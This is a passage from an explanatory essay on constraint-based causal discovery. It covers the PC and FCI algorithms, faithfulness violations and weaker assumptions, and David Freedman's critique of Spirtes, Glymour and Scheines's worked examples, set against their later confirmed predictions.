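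The same test flags one of Freedman's examples. In it, X affects Y and Z, which both affect W, and Freedman chooses the coefficients so that the reversed graph, in which W comes first, gives exactly the same correlations. Y and Z are then independent given X, and also independent given W. PC stops at the first separating variable it finds, so it points the arrows at W if it tries X first, and at X if it tries W first. Conservative PC, a variant that Joseph Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes published in 2006, also checks the other separating sets, finds the conflict, and leaves the directions undetermined. In simulations with moderate sample sizes, it was significantly more accurate than PC, even when faithfulness held.

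Other violations can't be detected from the measured variables. Birth control pills can promote thrombosis through a chemical that clots the blood, but they can also prevent it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly and the data contained only pills, pregnancy and thrombosis, the independencies would fit a graph in which pills and thrombosis both cause pregnancy, and PC would report that graph. Measuring the clotting chemical as well makes the conflict detectable, because pills and thrombosis are then independent both unconditionally and conditional on the chemical and pregnancy together. The violation in Freedman's rival theory for the collider is also undetectable, as is the one in Robins's example at a = −0.16, where the three observed variables look exactly like a causal chain.

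A method can also avoid a misleading test. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a case in which one variable affects another and both affect a third. Conditioning on the third creates a negative association that exactly cancels the association between the first two. The paper's algorithm first identifies the third variable as an effect and then does not condition on it when testing whether the first two are independent, so it still recovers the correct equivalence class.

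### Weaker assumptions and more cautious tests

Spirtes and Zhang recover uniform consistency with a weaker assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness. It applies only to triangles, meaning three variables with an arrow between each pair. The partial correlation between any two of them must be at least k times the size of the direct effect between them. If the third variable is a collider, this must hold given any set that contains it; otherwise, it must hold given any set that does not. With k = 0.2, a direct effect of 0.5 requires a partial correlation of at least 0.1, but a direct effect of 0.01 requires only 0.002. Strong faithfulness would exclude an effect as weak as 0.01.

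Spirtes and Zhang's algorithm may miss an arrow, but as the sample grows, the probability that it misstates any coefficient by more than a chosen margin goes to zero uniformly. The proof covers linear models with normal noise, a fixed number of variables and no unmeasured common causes. The algorithm may return "Unknown" for any coefficient, or even for all of them, and this never counts as an error. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness, and they leave open whether a similar result is possible with hidden common causes.

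Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions*, extended several weaker forms of faithfulness to data with hidden causes. They call these forms conservative because, whenever some graph is faithful to the data, each form excludes exactly the same graphs as faithfulness does. The method therefore keeps its power, but it still makes the error in Robins's example. At a = −0.16 the chain is faithful to the observed data, so each of the weaker assumptions excludes the true graph.

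Other researchers have stopped relying on exact independence. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) calls cancelling paths a long-standing obstacle and proposes quantitative criteria instead, while *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) uses data from interventions. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, keeps PC but reverses its test. Ordinary PC deletes a line when it fails to find an association. In a small sample, that failure may mean only that the test was weak. Malinsky's version, which he revised in April 2026, keeps the line unless the data show that the association is smaller than a chosen threshold.

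In Robins's example, with a = −0.10, 200 cases and a threshold of 2/√n, the reversed test would treat X and Z as independent given Y in about 18 percent of samples, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary test.

Malinsky compared the two versions on simulated data from dense graphs with ten variables. The models were linear with normal noise and no hidden causes, which should suit PC, yet ordinary PC missed up to 40 percent of the true lines even in large samples. In one typical run with 6,400 cases, the true graph had 30 lines, ordinary PC found 19, and the reversed version kept 38. The reversed version keeps too many lines, which is the safer error when choosing which confounders to adjust for. Its theoretical guarantee still assumes faithfulness and a minimum size for nonzero partial correlations.

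Malinsky also applied both versions to a US health survey of 3,255 people aged 65 and over, to study whether an industrial chemical, PFNA, affects blood sugar. Ordinary PC, testing at the 5 percent level, deleted 20 of the 28 possible lines and left no connection between the chemical and blood sugar, a result he considers implausible. The reversed version deleted six. It found no directions beyond those he had supplied, which left open whether body mass index or kidney function was a confounder or a consequence of exposure. The graphs it did not rule out gave 16 different estimates of the chemical's effect, the largest more than four times the smallest.

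## What the worked examples showed

The third verdict in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* was that the SGS examples point to failure. SGS had recommended algorithms like theirs over multiple regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several variables while the others stay fixed. They wrote that nobody without strong causal knowledge should use regression to pick out causes from uncontrolled data. Freedman got a copy of TETRAD from Scheines and Spirtes, ran it on two of the book's data sets, recalculated the regression for a third, and reported "one small disaster after another".

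### Education and age at first birth

In 1980 the sociologists Rindfuss, Bumpass and St. John studied 1,766 American mothers aged 35 to 44. They asked whether schooling delays motherhood or early motherhood cuts schooling short, and concluded that nearly all the influence runs from schooling to age at first birth. SGS reported that PC found a model with the arrow in that direction, after they specified that neither schooling nor age at first birth causes background variables such as race, religion and early smoking. PC could not have confirmed the whole conclusion, because it assumes that influence between any two variables never runs both ways, a possibility the sociologists had set out to test.

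Freedman estimated the effects in the SGS model. Women who had smoked before 16 appeared to have their first child 2.1 years later than otherwise similar women, and women from broken homes 1.9 years later. Both figures are surprising, since early smoking and broken homes usually go with earlier childbearing. The smoking figure came from a data-entry error. SGS had reversed some signs when they computed their covariance matrix from the published statistics. With the right signs, early smokers had their first child 0.9 years earlier. The figure for broken homes stayed at about two years later, so that oddity comes from the original data or their coding. Freedman was willing to forgive the error, but he did not excuse SGS for failing to comment on signs that made no sense in a causal model.

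SGS also omitted the arrows among the background variables from their published graph. When Freedman had TETRAD draw them, the graph showed race and religion as causes of the region where a woman grew up. The region variable is 1 for the South and 0 for everywhere else, but the model treats it as a weighted sum of its causes plus normal noise, which can take any value. Race and religion explained only 16 percent of its variance, so Freedman saw no way to defend the equation even as an approximation. The graph TETRAD produced from the faulty SGS matrix showed smoking before 16 as a cause of the broken home.

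That last arrow appeared partly because Freedman left out an extra restriction that SGS had used, which was that smoking could not cause the family background variables. But that restriction would not have removed the arrows from race and religion to region. The program's output also indicated that some variables had unmeasured common causes, and it was uninformative when Freedman stopped assuming causal sufficiency. So these data support very little by SGS's own methods. Glymour did not include the birth study among the successes he listed in 1999.

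### The Armed Forces Qualification Test

The AFQT is a weighted sum of some of the subtests that US military recruits take. SGS had the AFQT total and seven subtest scores for 6,224 people, and wanted to find out which of the seven go into the total. The person who supplied the data had told them that all seven did. According to SGS, regression gave all seven significant coefficients, while PC selected three: arithmetical reasoning, numerical operations and word knowledge.

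PC was right. Until January 1989 the total was made up of arithmetical reasoning, word knowledge, paragraph comprehension and half of numerical operations, but the data did not include paragraph comprehension.

Freedman then ran the regression himself. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and by convention it counts as significant if it is above about 2 or below about -2.

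| Subtest | Coefficient | t-statistic | Part of the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word knowledge | 1.17 | 40.5 | Yes |
| Arithmetical reasoning | 1.03 | 36.4 | Yes |
| Numerical operations | 0.24 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Mathematical knowledge | −0.24 | −8.7 | No |
| General science | −0.13 | −4.6 | No |
| Electronics information | −0.03 | −1.3 | No |
| Mechanical comprehension | 0.03 | 1.3 | No |

Two of the coefficients are not significant, contrary to what SGS had said. Two more are negative, and test designers avoid subtests that lower the total. Freedman therefore guessed the same three components that PC selected, and concluded that ordinary methods were enough. In his 1999 account, Glymour corrects the claim about regression without noting the change, writing that regression excludes two subtests and PC excludes four.

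PC still comes out slightly ahead. Significance tests alone would have left five subtests in the total, and Freedman used his knowledge of how psychometricians build tests to eliminate two of those. PC needed different outside knowledge, that the total does not cause the subtests. Without it, TETRAD identified the total as the cause. Freedman also pointed out that the problem was unusually easy because the total is by definition a linear combination of its components.

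The rest of the output was much worse. It contained a cycle in which mechanical comprehension causes arithmetical reasoning, which causes word knowledge, which causes general science, which causes mechanical comprehension. SGS's causal graphs exclude cycles. This one probably arose because the subtests share unmeasured causes, such as schooling and general ability. PC orients lines a few at a time, so the arrows can contradict one another when causal sufficiency fails. Glymour does not mention the cycle when he counts the example as a success. The cycle doesn't make the three components wrong, but a user who did not already know the formula would have had trouble deciding which arrows to believe.

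Freedman also argued that the data could not have determined the right answer. He defined three hidden scores, two of which include a small random quantity U while the third includes −2U. The U terms cancel, so the three scores add up exactly to the old AFQT formula. On this theory, the total is the sum of the hidden scores and none of the seven subtests is a component, but the observed data are the same. Faithfulness rules this theory out, as it does his rival theory for the collider. He therefore said that PC and regression had both "made the right guess".

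### Foreign investment and political exclusion

Timberlake and Williams (1984) used data from 72 countries to argue that foreign investment promotes dictatorship. Their outcome, political exclusion, measures how far a regime keeps its citizens out of politics. Its correlation with foreign investment is slightly negative, at −0.175. Investment has a positive coefficient, 0.23, only when the regression also includes energy development and the lack of civil liberties. SGS suggested that Timberlake and Williams had confused cause and effect.

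Freedman said that the SGS argument amounts to treating a correlation of −0.175 as zero. The correlation is about 1.5 standard errors from zero if the 72 countries are a random sample from some larger set and the variables are normal, assumptions he called "time-honored but madcap". He accepted them for the sake of argument, set the correlation to exactly zero, and ran the regression again. The change was supposed to discredit the model but made it look stronger, raising the coefficient on investment to 0.44 and the share of variance explained from 81 to 93 percent.

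But the rival explanation predicts this too. If political exclusion and foreign investment both affect civil liberties, then civil liberties is a collider, and holding it fixed creates an association between the other two. If we set the correlation between investment and exclusion to zero, keep the reported correlations with civil liberties, and regress exclusion on the other two variables, investment gets a coefficient of 0.40 even if it has no effect on exclusion. A larger coefficient is therefore no evidence for Timberlake and Williams's explanation.

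The SGS argument doesn't depend on −0.175 being zero, either. Glymour says that the group's original 1987 analysis relied on two partial correlations: exclusion with investment given energy development, and energy development with civil liberties given exclusion. Calculated from the published correlations, these are −0.02 and −0.03. With 72 countries, each has a standard error of about 0.12, so the true values may not be zero, but both estimates are much closer to zero than the −0.175 Freedman attacked.

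In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, a later survey of their methods, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues claim only that their alternative models are at least as well supported as the regression. Timberlake and Williams had not said which 72 countries they used, and did not answer when Scheines asked how they had obtained the correlations. Freedman would not defend the regression and thought SGS might well be right that it confused cause and effect. The two sides agreed that the study had not established its conclusion. PC supplied a specific alternative and a specific reason why the regression might mislead, which is useful even though the data are too few to confirm it.

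### Smoking and lung cancer

Smoking appears in graphs throughout the 1993 book, but the graphs are all hypothetical. When SGS discuss the actual evidence, they review the literature in prose and run no algorithm. They criticize both the statisticians who doubted that smoking causes cancer and the epidemiologists who were convinced it does, and they call the epidemiologists' criteria for causation "an intellectual disgrace". Elsewhere they accept that smoking causes lung cancer, and Freedman asked why they did so if they did not believe the evidence.

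He considered it remarkable that SGS had not used their own methods on the most famous causal question in epidemiology. His explanation of why the epidemiologists were right also suggests why the methods would have been hard to use. The case against smoking combined death certificates, autopsies, comparisons of patients with healthy people, long-term follow-up, twin studies, dose-response curves and animal experiments. PC and FCI, as SGS presented them in 1993, take a single table of data, so running them on one smoking survey would have left out most of the evidence that made the case convincing.

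In a 2015 talk, *Causal Discovery by Computer*, Glymour returned to the subject, again with hypothetical data. He supposed that people whose parents smoked are more likely to smoke but no more likely to get cancer, while smokers are more likely to get cancer. If smoking caused cancer, the parents' smoking would raise their children's risk by making them more likely to smoke. Since it does not in this example, the association between smoking and cancer must have another explanation. He also supposed that a person's job is associated with cancer but not with smoking, which rules out early cancers leading people to smoke and leaves only a common cause.

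This is a fair answer to Fisher's general claim that associations can never tell these explanations apart. It would not have worked well against his hypothesis of a shared gene, because children inherit genes from their parents. Parents who smoked would then have more children with cancer even if smoking were harmless, and the pattern Glymour describes would not appear.

### Why simulations did not persuade Freedman

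Freedman acknowledged that SGS had one set of convincing results, which came from simulations. In a simulation, the researcher chooses a causal graph, generates data from it, and checks whether the algorithm can recover the graph. The SGS algorithms did very well at this. Freedman set the results aside because the code that generates the data guarantees that the assumptions he doubted are true. The results show how the algorithms perform when those assumptions hold, but he wanted to know whether they hold in the real world.

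Simulations can still compare methods that share those assumptions. Glymour describes a large study that used structures typical of social science, with randomly chosen coefficients. The standard programs of the 1980s started from an initial model and repeatedly added the connection that most improved the fit, without keeping alternatives. They reached the correct model in 11 to 13 percent of cases. The group's 1987 program kept several candidates and returned a set that contained the correct model more than 90 percent of the time. Even a random pick from that set would have been right in over 40 percent of cases.

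The comparison gave social scientists who already trusted the standard programs good reason to switch, but Freedman did not trust those programs, so it gave him no reason to trust their replacement. The study also used random coefficients, which make exact cancellation practically impossible, so it could not test faithfulness.

Glymour later set a stricter standard in *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery*. Simulations should "explore the bounds of failure, not just easy cases", and users should have some idea how wrong a search can be when its assumptions fail. Meeting it would answer part of Freedman's complaint, but someone would still have to find out which failures occur in real data.

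### Predictions checked against other evidence

The group's first independently confirmed result came in 1987, when their program predicted the order in which a well-known questionnaire had asked several of its questions. "Perhaps we were lucky," Glymour wrote of this prediction. The program relied on equations that the psychologist Charles Spearman had discovered. If four answers reflect one underlying attitude and do not influence one another, multiplying the correlation between answers 1 and 2 by the correlation between 3 and 4 gives the same result as multiplying the correlation between 1 and 3 by the correlation between 2 and 4. When one answer influences another, equations of this kind can fail, so the data can contain evidence of the order of the questions.

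By 1999 he could list five more cases, including the AFQT. The best of them concerns Spartina, a salt-marsh grass. The biologist Linthurst had collected 45 samples from nine sites in the Cape Fear estuary in North Carolina to learn which of 14 soil properties most affected the grass's growth. His data became the main example in a regression textbook, where each technique gave a different answer. Multiple regression picked potassium and copper. Stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables one at a time, picked acidity, magnesium, calcium and copper. PC found, at three different significance levels, that only acidity could be a direct cause.

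Glymour and his colleagues then obtained Linthurst's thesis, which reported a greenhouse experiment that varied acidity, salinity and aeration. Glymour wrote in 1999 that only acidity had mattered. Spirtes and colleagues report that acidity affected growth at every level of salinity, but that salinity also affected growth at pH 6, though not at pH 4 or 8. They argue that this still agrees with PC, because nearly all the wild samples came from soil that was either very acid or nearly neutral to alkaline, and only four were within half a unit of pH 6. The argument is reasonable, and they describe the confirmation as partial. The experiment varied only one of the 13 properties that PC had ruled out, and samples from the same site are not fully independent.

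Even so, PC produced a causal conclusion from observational data that conflicted with the regression results and the biologist's expectations, and an experiment mostly supported it. Freedman wrote in 1997 that SGS "do not have any success stories". He did not discuss the Spartina example, which comes directly between the AFQT and foreign investment examples in SGS's 1993 book.

In two of Glymour's other cases, as in the AFQT case, the direction of causation was never in doubt. One used the light reflected from a rock to identify its minerals. From a library of 135 minerals, the program picked calcite and dolomite for a rock from the Mojave Desert, and a laboratory found dolomite with veins of calcite. In a test on 191 rocks, a simplified version of PC did about as well as a human expert on all but one class of minerals. The other case involved a Swedish satellite whose instrument was giving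 implausible readings for ions in space. Physicists used the program to work out which readings they could trust, and recalibrating the software halved the discrepancy with theory. These results are useful, but the program only had to select the relevant causes, which is easier than finding out what causes what.

The remaining case is weaker. In 1993 Druzdzel and Glymour predicted that a university could reduce its dropout rate by raising the average SAT score of its entering class. Carnegie Mellon changed its scholarship formula, scores rose, and dropout fell. But the university raised the average by enrolling different students, not by improving anyone's score. If students with higher scores drop out less often for any reason, enrolling more of them should reduce dropout. In Freedman's terms, the university selected on SAT scores, and an ordinary association is enough to predict the result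 of selection. Glymour also does not mention a comparison with universities that kept their old formula.

Spirtes and colleagues also describe a case with a real intervention. Carnegie Mellon's online course in causal reasoning included voluntary exercises, which students could not do if they studied from printouts. FCI's results on data from 2002 implied that discouraging printing and encouraging the exercises would raise final grades. In 2003 the instructors advised students accordingly, and the students changed their behavior. FCI's graph for the new data matched the one expected from the intervention. Spirtes and colleagues do not say whether grades rose.

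The survey also reports failures. On data for 398 cars, PC's graph showed fuel economy causing a car's weight and horsepower, which the survey calls "clearly false". On data for 517 forest fires in Portugal, PC found no connection between the area burned and any of the weather variables that experts had chosen as predictors. A newer algorithm, kPC, which can handle nonlinear relationships, gave more sensible results in both cases. But the graphs were judged by whether they looked plausible, and matching what people already believe doesn't show that a method can correct those beliefs.

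Survey data, which Freedman cared about most, have produced predictions but little confirmation. From a study of 10,318 Wisconsin high school seniors, PC implies that if parents who did not encourage their children began to do so, the share planning to attend college would rise from 9.5 to 48.4 percent. FCI implies a rise from 6.3 to 57.2 percent. Spirtes and colleagues describe the two sets of estimates as close, although the increases are 39 and 51 percentage points. They cite no experiment that could decide between the two sets.

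Glymour himself said in 1999 that on social data the programs often return a tangle of connections, or results that change with the significance level. He gave the data behind *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and social class, as a typical example, and said that nothing about causes follows from them. He considered this a merit of the method, since regression would have returned an answer anyway. Freedman had been saying something similar about such data.

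### Later statements

Freedman wrote in 1997 that there might be successful cases he had not found, and that past failure need not continue. He expected more from better measurement, research design and theory than from "fancier statistics". His assessment of the SGS program does not seem to have changed. A 2009 collection of his papers, which Collier and colleagues edited after his death, reprints "The Grand Leap", including its verdict that the algorithms had no real successes.

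Pearl (2015) gives a different account in *David Freedman, Statistics, and Structural Equation Models*. Drawing on more than 200 emails, he says that Freedman began to convert to causal thinking around 1994. Freedman later wrote about "response schedules", equations for how one variable would respond to changes in another, and Pearl considers these the same structural equations that Freedman had spent years ridiculing. Pearl's explanation is that Freedman could not bring himself to admit the error, but he calls this speculation, and he was a party to the quarrel. One can accept equations as a way of stating causal claims and still doubt that an algorithm can find the right ones. Freedman's 1997 and 1999 attacks on SGS both came after the conversion Pearl describes.

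Glymour's 2015 talk listed applications to acid rain, lead and IQ, gene regulation and autism. For autism, a graphical search on brain scans correctly classified 99 percent of autistic people and 92 percent of the others. That is impressive as diagnosis, but it does not require the graphs to be causally correct. On his last slide, headed "The Big Task for Big Data", Glymour wrote that it remained to show that the methods could discover "novel, important causal relations that can be experimentally confirmed".
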